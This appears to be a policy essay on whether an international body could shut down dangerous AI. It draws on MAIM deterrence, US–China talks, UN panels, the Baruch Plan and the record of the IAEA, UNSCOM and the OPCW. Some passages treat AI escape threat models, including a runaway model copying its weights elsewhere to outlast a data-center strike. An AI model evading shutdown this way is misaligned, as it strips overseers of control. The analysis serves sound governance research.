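Rival states might also restrain each other without agreeing on who should hold the switch. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate the world or escape control, and that no country would try because each would expect to be sabotaged. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

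The threats would escalate in steps:

1. Spies find out what a rival is building.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil the training, for example by tampering with the data.
3. Open cyberattacks hit the data center's cooling or its power plant.
4. Missiles destroy the data center or its power plant.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think attacks would be hard to prevent. An underground data center takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend building data centers far from cities, making clear what would provoke an attack, and letting rivals inspect each other's projects. They also mention "joint off-switches", which several countries could use together to disable a project.

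"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger one, such as hacking. It also argues that countries would break a treaty that wasn't backed by force. MIRI's draft treaty addresses this with inspections and enforcement measures called Protective Actions. In a serious dispute between the United States and China, either country could block the treaty's council and might then fall back on sabotage, so the two proposals could lead to similar outcomes. The treaty would still give both sides more information and clearer limits before they reached that point.

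*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that MAIM, though meant to keep the peace, could start a war if AI projects learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, leaving missiles as the only remaining threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), another MIRI publication, expresses considerable uncertainty about whether such a standoff is likely and how stable it would be.

Secret sabotage also makes a poor warning. Hendrycks and colleagues favor attacks that leave few traces, and point out that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide them. But a government that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary fault won't learn that it has crossed a line. It may also blame a rival for a fault that nobody caused. The open steps on the escalation ladder are clearer warnings, but they carry a much greater risk of war.

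MAIM has further problems as a shutdown switch. A rival could attack a safe project only because it was ahead. A rival could also miss a dangerous project, because a company usually learns of an accident before foreign spies do. And if the model had already copied itself elsewhere, destroying its data center would not stop it. MAIM is more plausible as a reason for governments to negotiate than as a way to stop a runaway system.

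### What the United States, China and the EU want

No major power is close to giving an international body the authority to shut down AI systems. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI".

The Trump administration has been more willing to talk to China directly. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes it as covering the technology's risks and benefits.

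Reports differ on how firmly Trump and Xi committed to a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* presents it as settled, but Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, says they agreed only to discuss it. Mills also reports that Trump intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay "under human control". In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts said that the two countries shared a risk but that competition loomed.

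A working incident channel would provide one part of ControlAI's switch, a quick way for one leader to warn another, but each government could still ignore the warning.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The agreement gives neither side a right to inspect or stop the other's systems.

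China is more open to international institutions. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and spread the benefits of AI, but that role falls far short of letting foreigners shut down a Chinese model.

The European Union has relied mainly on its own AI Act, which allows a model to be withdrawn only from the European market. It has also signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties to the convention review how they apply it, but they can't order each other to stop a system, and they don't have to apply it to national security work.

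### What the UN can and cannot do

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military AI. The panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it, so the panel can describe a danger but can't inspect a company or order a shutdown. The panel somewhat resembles the scientific commission that Ho and colleagues described in 2023.

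The UN scientific panel published its preliminary report on July 1, 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act. Yoshua Bengio, one of its co-chairs, said science can't currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Findings like these could help governments agree in advance on what should trigger a shutdown, but a yearly report would come too late to alert them that a particular model had escaped.

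The panel's influence will also depend on whether governments trust it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that the panel must be independent enough to be credible while staying attuned to political realities.

The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on July 6. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) describes two days of talks among governments, technology companies, academics and civil society. The participants can share information and look for common ground, but they can't bind anyone. By November, new co-chairs were planning a second dialogue. Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urges them to build it around the panel's findings.

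The Security Council is the only UN body that might already be able to order a shutdown. The UN Charter lets it impose binding measures on states when it finds a threat to international peace, and a rogue AI attacking several countries could qualify. The council has no AI inspectors and no means of stopping a data center, so it would depend on the government of the country where the data center is located. The United States and China could each veto an order to stop a data center on their own territory.

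## The attempt to put atomic energy under an international authority, 1945 to 1957

In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and the plants that could turn it into bombs. No country would be able to use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for building atomic bombs, and the United States would give up its own bombs once the system worked. Governments have probably never come closer to giving an international body direct control of a decisive technology. The plan failed, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957, had few of the powers the Americans had proposed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the failure for lessons about AI and other new technologies.

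The idea of international control predated the bomb. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged President Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the American bomb project and begin talks before an arms race started, but Roosevelt mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk. After Hiroshima, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate military defense against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. The Soviet Union agreed in December 1945 to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946. The United States then had to decide what to propose to the commission.

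### Why inspectors would not be enough

Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee that gave the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and three business executives. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), now better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. In it, they unanimously rejected the obvious plan, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they kept their word.

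The main difficulty was that most of the steps in making fuel for power stations were much the same as those in making bombs, so inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onward. The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. Inspectors would also have to keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked.

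An inspection agency that did no research of its own would also fall behind the science and miss factories that used methods it didn't know about. The consultants doubted that good scientists would join such an agency, because they thought policing work offered a motive "pathetically inadequate" to the "immense and dreary task". Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

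### An authority that would own the mines and plants

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself, owning and running the uranium mines, the refineries and the plants that made material for bombs. Governments and companies could still run safer reactors under license. As both the holder of the shutdown switch and the operator of its plants, the Authority could have closed one without asking a government to carry out the order.

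Ownership would also have made violations much easier to recognize. If only the Authority could lawfully refine uranium, anyone else's refinery would break the rules, whatever its purpose. H.R. 9917, by contrast, would require American officials to decide whether an AI system had pursued an unintended goal. The consultants suggested that if the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the host government to let inspectors in.

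All this depended on uranium, the only natural material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The consultants acknowledged that control would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. They were right about uranium but wrong on two other technical points:

- They expected to be able to "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is not technically possible.
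- They thought people might never learn to reproduce the sun's nuclear reactions, which join light atoms together. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which uses such reactions, in November 1952. Fortunately for the consultants' argument, a hydrogen bomb still needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off.

The Authority could not have defended a plant against the host country's army, and the consultants thought a UN guard would be little more than a token. They therefore wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among countries to create a "strategic balance". If one country seized the plants on its territory, everyone would know, and the others would have similar plants on their own soil. In 1946 all the large plants were in the United States, so other countries had to rely on American goodwill or build their own.

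The strategic balance would have discouraged a seizure, but it would not have let the Authority shut down a plant that a government had already seized. Once a government was determined to defy the Authority, the Authority's control would have ended, and the other governments would have had to take over their own plants and prepare for war.

### What Baruch changed

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the UN, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and insisted on revising it.

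Baruch's biggest additions concerned punishment. In his speech of June 14, 1946, he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of countries that broke the agreement (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Offenses would include possessing a bomb illegally, seizing one of the Authority's plants and deliberately interfering with its work. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.

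Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such a punishment. Baruch wanted to remove that veto in atomic matters because "the bomb does not wait upon debate." He estimated that a country could build a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Baruch also weakened the rule on ownership. His plan required the Authority's ownership or management only of dangerous activities, and it let the Authority choose different kinds of control for different uranium deposits. This left more room for private mining companies.

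Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the fight over the veto was pointless. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, argued that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they thought necessary, including by going to war. This seems right for the two strongest powers, since no Security Council vote could have made it safe to punish the United States or the Soviet Union. Ending the veto might have helped against a smaller country with a powerful friend on the Council. But the proposal gave the Soviet Union, which expected the Americans and their allies to outvote it, a strong reason to refuse. Baruch had also told the American public that the veto issue was so important that he could hardly compromise on it later.

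### The Soviet proposal and the order of steps

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, offered a different plan on June 19. Countries would sign a ban on making, keeping or using atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months of the ban taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. One committee would organize the exchange of scientific information and another would watch over the ban. Both would be under the Security Council, where the veto would remain.

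By the end of July, Gromyko was insisting that the Council could also impose sanctions on violators. He said the Americans had "greatly exaggerated" the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. But the Council could never have imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union or the United States, because either could have vetoed them.

Only the United States had atomic bombs, so the three-month deadline would have applied only to it. The Americans would have had to disarm before they had any reliable way to tell whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think the Soviet government expected the Americans to refuse.

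The American plan put inspection before disarmament, so the Soviet Union would have given up the most in the early steps. The Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium, including Soviet deposits. The United States would stop making bombs only after the controls were working. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies, and the Americans asked to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have taken the information and then walked away. The survey and later inspections might also have revealed targets for American bombers.

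This order predated Baruch. The consultants had made control of uranium the Authority's first job, and Acheson's committee had left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Barnard and colleagues assured American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, their country would be in a "favorable position" with regard to atomic weapons. That may have reassured Congress, but the Soviet government could infer from it that a collapse would leave the Soviet Union at a disadvantage.

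A fairer order of steps would have been hard to find. The Soviet Union couldn't take back information about its deposits once it had revealed them, while the United States would still know how to build bombs after destroying the ones it had. The two governments could have exchanged smaller concessions at the same time, such as a halt in American bomb production in return for a survey of one Soviet region, but each would have had to trust the other to take the next step.

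### The vote in December 1946

The commission approved the principles of Baruch's plan on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called the vote a triumph for the American plan. But the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto.

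By then the two sides disagreed less about inspection than they had in June. Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote, so no country could veto individual visits. He still refused to give up the veto over punishment. Kihss was too optimistic in reporting that this was the only major disagreement, since Gromyko also wanted an early ban on the bomb, while the Americans wanted the ban to be part of a wider control treaty.

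In June 1947 the Soviet Union made a new proposal. Bertrand Goldschmidt, the French delegation's scientific adviser, described it in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) as very similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. That August, Gromyko rejected detailed plans for the control agency as a threat to national sovereignty, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Russia Rejects Atomic Energy Control Plan* (1947). The commission reported in 1948 that it was deadlocked. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

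Before the first Soviet atomic test, some Americans wanted to stop the Soviet program by force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed telling the Soviet government to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. Truman never did this. The public was tired of war, and an attack might have led the Soviet army to occupy much of Europe. The United States also had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and a poor idea of where to aim them.

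### Why the plan failed

The simplest explanation is that Joseph Stalin wanted a bomb. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, he had begun a crash program to build one. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

Stalin's position did change, though. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation at the UN commission, warned Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any kind of verification. In November Stalin approved Molotov's proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. The Wilson Center cautions that this doesn't show he thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. He also wanted to stop the Americans from gaining politically from their atomic monopoly, and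 offering a reasonable-sounding alternative would help him do that.

Others put more of the blame on the United States, which insisted on keeping its bombs until the end of the process. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to protect Europe, because the United States was quickly sending its soldiers home and the Soviet army was much larger. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating only for propaganda. Gromyko said Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons. Since the United States never offered to stop making bombs early, nobody can be sure how Stalin would have responded.

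Secrecy made the Americans less willing to compromise. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, believed the Soviet Union lacked both good uranium and the skill to use poor uranium. One American war plan assumed the country's atomic monopoly would probably last until 1956. If officials had known it would end in 1949, they would have had more reason to trade it away while it was still worth something. But better information might also have made war more likely. Zaidi and Dafoe think credible evidence of Soviet progress could have strengthened the case for a preventive attack.

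The two governments also distrusted each other too much for any design to satisfy both. They were quarreling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and the Americans had discovered Soviet spies in their bomb project. Skobel'tsyn expected that any international authority would probably be American in practice. To reassure the United States, inspectors would have needed to see so much of the Soviet Union that Stalin would have considered them a threat to his rule. Goldschmidt called the failure a tragedy of mutual distrust.

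Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough, and that better-run negotiations would probably not have saved it. They think success would have required something drastic, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military power on both sides. Their account seems the most convincing, although historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Baruch's demands on the veto probably made agreement even less likely, but dropping them would not have ended Stalin's bomb program or settled the dispute over the order of steps.

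### How the IAEA got its weaker powers

On December 8, 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a new agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN. Both superpowers had atomic bombs by then. Under his proposal, they would keep their mines and plants but contribute some of their nuclear material to the agency, which would store it and help other countries use it for medicine, farming and electricity.

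Eisenhower still hoped to slow the arms race. Fischer, in *Looking back*, explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency was meant to reduce American and Soviet nuclear stocks until neither country had enough for a surprise knockout blow. In time it would also monitor a freeze on new production. Fischer lists four main tasks that Eisenhower had in mind for the agency and says that, when it began work in 1957, none was likely to be carried out soon.

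The Soviet government was skeptical at first but joined the negotiations, partly because it didn't want the United States to dominate peaceful nuclear work around the world. It also supported India and other developing countries that objected to the proposed controls. Governments adopted the agency's founding treaty, the IAEA Statute, in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957.

| Power | Acheson-Lilienthal Report, 1946 | Baruch Plan, 1946 | IAEA Statute, 1957 |
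| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium mines | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority controls them, by various methods | Governments and companies keep them |
| Plants that make bomb material | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority manages them and owns what they make | Governments keep them |
| Inspection | Part of running and licensing plants, with a possible court request for other sites | Free access for the Authority's staff | Projects the agency helps and activities that governments submit |
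| Punishment | Other countries decide how to respond | Swift and certain, with no veto | The agency can withdraw its help, suspend a member's rights and report to the Security Council |
| Existing bombs | Countries give them up at a stage to be negotiated | The United States gives them up once controls work | Countries keep them |

The IAEA could therefore stop helping a country's nuclear program, but it couldn't shut down a plant that the country ran by itself. It relied mainly on inspection, which the consultants had rejected as inadequate, and its inspections covered only part of the world's nuclear activity. A serious case would go to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch had tried to remove still applied.

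One of the consultants' ideas survived in the IAEA, which both promotes nuclear energy and checks for misuse. The consultants had argued that scientists would rather work for a body that developed useful technology than for one that only policed it, and that governments would accept such a body more readily. Countries that wanted the IAEA's help had a reason to let its inspectors in.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

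The Baruch Plan is a single case, and a different Soviet leader might have been enough to change the result, so it can't show how likely a similar plan for AI would be to fail. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend learning from how the people involved reasoned and negotiated rather than from the outcome alone. The dispute over the order of steps, for example, could easily recur. If inspectors had to visit Chinese data centers before the United States limited its own AI development, China would have much the same complaint that the Soviet Union had in 1946.

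The negotiators also had an easier task in some ways. Only one country had the bomb, and its government owned the plants it was offering to hand over. Private companies own most frontier AI models, and people already use AI widely, so a government would have to give up much more useful work. On the other hand, Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that today's great powers knew more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and that their interests conflicted less.

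Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, but counting them would not keep track of the models. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so it would not create the kind of shortage that appears in a plant's accounts when someone steals uranium.

The strategic balance would also give less protection. Baruch expected about a year's warning between the seizure of a plant and the first bomb. A government that seized an international data center with a trained model inside might be able to use the model the same day. Other countries could respond by taking over the data centers on their own territory, but they would have very little time.

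Goldschmidt's recollections support acting early. The United States had only about half a dozen atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about two dozen in mid-1948, and he argued that with so few it could not have hidden a large number from inspectors. Forty years later the superpowers had tens of thousands, and nobody could have been sure that a country had declared them all. Inspectors would likewise find it easier to account for AI chips and models before they became widespread, although governments would then have less evidence that the danger justified inspections.

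Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about the plan's lessons for AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The IAEA is evidence for this, since governments accepted it after rejecting the Authority. But they accepted it partly because the countries with bombs could keep them. The American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 weapons in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. An AI agency designed on the same terms might inspect most of the world but leave out the most powerful systems in the United States and China.

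## How independent international inspection bodies have been

Supporters of an international shutdown switch hope that a body belonging to no single company or country would use it impartially. Existing international bodies have done better on impartiality than on power. Inspectors have repeatedly reported findings that powerful governments didn't want to hear. But governments have nearly always kept the power to decide what to do next, and some have used inspections to spy, dismissed the inspectors' chief or shut inspectors out.

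The table compares five arrangements. UNSCOM was the UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has enforced the ban on chemical weapons since 1997. The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor outside national waters.

| Body | Who appoints the head | Who pays | Who can block it | Access | What it can stop |
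| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA | A board of 35 governments, with all members' approval | Members, in fixed shares | Nobody on the board, but five states at the UN Security Council | Declared nuclear sites, and more where a state has agreed | Only its own help to a country |
| UNSCOM, 1991–1999 | The UN secretary-general | Iraqi funds, and governments that lent staff | The five permanent members of the Security Council | Anywhere in Iraq, on paper | Banned weapons programs, by destroying them |
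| OPCW | All members, on a council's recommendation | Members, in fixed shares | No single state | Declared sites, and any site if a member demands it | Nothing directly, though members can suspend a violator's rights |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No inspectorate to head | Members fund a tiny office | Five states at the Security Council | None | Nothing |
| Seabed Authority | All members, from a council's list | Members, and mining companies' fees | Three countries, if they belong to the same small voting group | Mainly the companies' own reports | Seabed operations, by emergency order |

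### American eavesdropping through UNSCOM

UNSCOM had the strongest powers of the five because Iraq had just lost a war. The 1991 ceasefire terms required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of about 690 tonnes of chemical agents and 48 missiles. In 1996 it also had Iraq's Al Hakam plant demolished. The plant had made germ weapons, and Iraq had passed it off as an animal-feed factory.

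UNSCOM depended heavily on a few governments, which lent it most of its inspectors and gave it aerial photographs and other intelligence. It needed the intelligence because Iraq was hiding things. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections for its own purposes. According to The Washington Post, American spies had hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's camera network and listened to the Iraqi military for about three years without telling UNSCOM.

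By then UNSCOM had already left Iraq. It withdrew in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days, and never returned. Iraq had complained for years that the inspectors were spies, and it now had evidence that some of them had been. The UN had no weapons inspectors in Iraq under this mandate for almost four years.

The spying didn't make UNSCOM's findings wrong. Iraq had concealed a biological weapons program, which it admitted only in 1995. But a country that expects inspectors to spy has a good reason to keep them out, even if it is following the rules. This problem would be worse with AI, because an inspector could copy a model's weights, which are the most valuable thing at the site.

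UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, employed its inspectors as UN staff and paid them with Iraqi oil money. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return. These rules seem sensible for an AI inspectorate too, though they can't stop a government from secretly recruiting an inspector.

### A correct finding about Iraq that did not prevent a war

The Security Council voted 15–0 on November 8, 2002, to give Iraq a final chance to cooperate, and inspectors returned on November 27. The IAEA handled the nuclear questions. On March 7, 2003, its director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the council that after 218 inspections at 141 sites, the agency had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. He also reported that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, which the United States had relied on, were not authentic.

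Vice President Dick Cheney said on March 16 that ElBaradei "frankly is wrong". The invasion began four days later. In 2004 the American-led search for Iraq's weapons concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991, so ElBaradei had been right.

In March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. His report is the best evidence that an international body can be impartial under pressure, because the United States was pushing for war and paid about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. The finding was correct, but the United States and its allies invaded Iraq later that month. An AI agency could likewise conclude that a foreign data center was harmless and fail to stop a government from bombing it.

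The United States later tried to deny ElBaradei a third term. It found too little support and no rival candidate, and the IAEA's board reappointed him in June 2005.

### Inspectors shut out of Iran

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations to account for nuclear material, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on June 22 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran accused the agency of giving the attackers a pretext. That seems unfair to the inspectors, because the agency's director-general, Rafael Grossi, said that month that they had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. But the agency couldn't control what governments did with its findings.

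Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating. Iran hasn't said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. Grossi told the board in November 2026 that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, an undamaged power station.

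The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and noted that Grossi saw no technical obstacle to inspections. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that this blamed the victim rather than the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran promises to resume its obligations once conditions allow, but not while it is under military threat. The threat is real, since a second war began on February 28, 2026, and again damaged nuclear sites, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* notes. But Iran also has an obvious interest in hiding its uranium from inspectors.

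Whoever is right, the bombing damaged the plants and caused the inspectors to lose track of the material. That is a serious problem for AI treaties that would rely on military strikes as a last resort, such as MIRI's draft, because model weights are much easier to move than uranium.

### The dismissal of José Bustani

Governments can also try to remove the person in charge. In May 2000 the OPCW's members reappointed its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, by acclamation for a second four-year term. In March 2002 the United States asked the Executive Council, a smaller group of members, to call for his resignation. The motion needed the support of two-thirds of all council members and failed, with 17 votes in favor, 5 against and 18 abstentions.

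The United States then called a special session of the full membership, which dismissed Bustani on April 22 by 48 votes to 7. Another 43 abstained, so slightly fewer than half of the participating countries voted to remove him.

The American complaints about Bustani included poor financial management, secrecy and low staff morale. Bustani has argued that the real reason for his removal was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. OPCW inspectors could then have gone to Iraq, which would have complicated the case for war. He also alleged that the United States threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed.

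Bustani took the case to the tribunal that hears the OPCW's employment disputes. The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered on July 16, 2003, set the dismissal aside. The judges found that the official reasons were "extremely vague" and that Bustani had been given no procedural protection. They reasoned that if members could remove a director-general whenever they liked, officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". Grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, in their view, but only after a hearing before an independent body. They didn't rule on the alleged funding threat or on Iraq.

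Bustani won his lost pay up to May 2005, plus €50,000 in damages and €5,000 in costs. He hadn't asked for his job back, and his successor had been running the OPCW for a year. The ruling makes a similar dismissal more expensive and more embarrassing, but it came 15 months after he was dismissed, too late to protect the office. If the head of an AI agency ordered a shutdown that a major power opposed, that power might need only a few weeks to assemble a majority to dismiss them.

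### The dispute over Douma

On April 7, 2018, an attack killed more than 40 people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. Syrian and Russian forces then took control of the town, and OPCW inspectors couldn't reach the site for two weeks. Their final report, in March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, probably chlorine.

Leaked documents soon revealed a disagreement inside the OPCW. One inspector had concluded that two gas cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would fit Russia's claim that rebels had staged the attack. Another complained that colleagues had edited doubts out of a draft. An OPCW inquiry concluded in February 2020 that the two men had not seen all the evidence and had breached confidentiality. In January 2023 a separate OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that a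 Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people.

The 2023 finding is much stronger than the leaked objections because the team had more evidence and examined the staging theory directly. Still, the OPCW investigated its own conduct in 2020, and an outside review would have been more convincing. That October, Russia invited Bustani, who had sided with the dissenting inspectors, to address the Security Council. The council voted six to three against hearing him, with six abstentions.

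The OPCW's power to name a culprit was controversial. Russia had used its veto in November 2017 to end an earlier UN investigation in Syria. In June 2018, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organization identify attackers itself. A body that decides by majority can therefore investigate even when a veto has ended a UN inquiry. But the OPCW could punish Syria only by suspending its voting rights, which members did in April 2021 after a finding about earlier attacks.

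Judging whether an AI system is out of control will probably be more like investigating the suspected 2018 chemical attack in Douma, Syria, than like counting missiles. Experts will have incomplete evidence, some will disagree, and the company or country that controls the site may delay their visit. An AI agency should decide in advance how to publish dissenting opinions, so that nobody has to leak them.

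### A chemical success and a biological failure

The OPCW's greatest achievement, verifying the destruction of all declared stockpiles, attracted much less attention. On July 7, 2023, the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, which were also the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that member countries had declared. Conditions were unusually good because the governments wanted to get rid of these weapons anyway, each could see that its rivals were doing the same, and inspectors could weigh and count what went into the furnaces.

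Inspectors could verify only what countries had declared. Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile in September 2017. Less than six months later, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent, and Britain blamed Russia. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed what the poison was but didn't say who had used it.

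Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site in another member country. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes against it within 12 hours, so a few allies can't block it. But no country has ever requested one. Governments may fear a demand in return, or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

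The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. For years after it took effect in 1975, the Soviet Union, one of the countries responsible for looking after the treaty, secretly ran a huge germ-weapons program. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia officially acknowledged the truth only in 1992, under President Boris Yeltsin.

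Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that inspectors wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of government laboratories and drug companies. AI companies could make the same arguments against inspections of their models.

A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council. In 2022 Russia asked the council to investigate its claims about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted in favor. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten council members abstained. Most governments considered the claims baseless, but the convention had no inspectors of its own to check them.

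### The Seabed Authority's power to suspend mining

The International Seabed Authority holds the closest thing to an international shutdown switch in force today. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (*UNCLOS*), it controls the mining of metal-rich rocks on the ocean floor outside national waters, for the benefit of humankind. Article 162 lets its 36-member Council issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend operations, to prevent serious harm to the marine environment.

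The original text of UNCLOS required a three-quarters majority for an emergency order, which would have expired after 30 days unless the Council confirmed it by consensus. The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* removed this rule. The Council now tries to reach consensus first. If that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority, unless a majority in any one of four voting groups opposes the decision. One group consists of four of the countries that have invested most in seabed mining, so three of them could stop an emergency order that the other 33 members supported.

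Approving a mining project is much easier. If the Authority's expert commission recommends a project, the Council can reject it only with a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every group, so two of the four investors can block a rejection. If the Council does nothing, the project is normally approved after 60 days. In the terms used for AI, the voting rules reduce the risk of wrongful shutdowns but create a high risk of missed ones.

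Many decisions at the Authority require two organs, one to propose and another to decide (Wolfrum 1995). For example, the expert commission can recommend an emergency order, but the Council decides whether to issue it. This separates technical judgment from politics, but it also takes time.

The Council has apparently never issued an emergency order. That is weak evidence about how well the power would work, because commercial mining hasn't started anywhere and companies have only explored the seabed and tested equipment.

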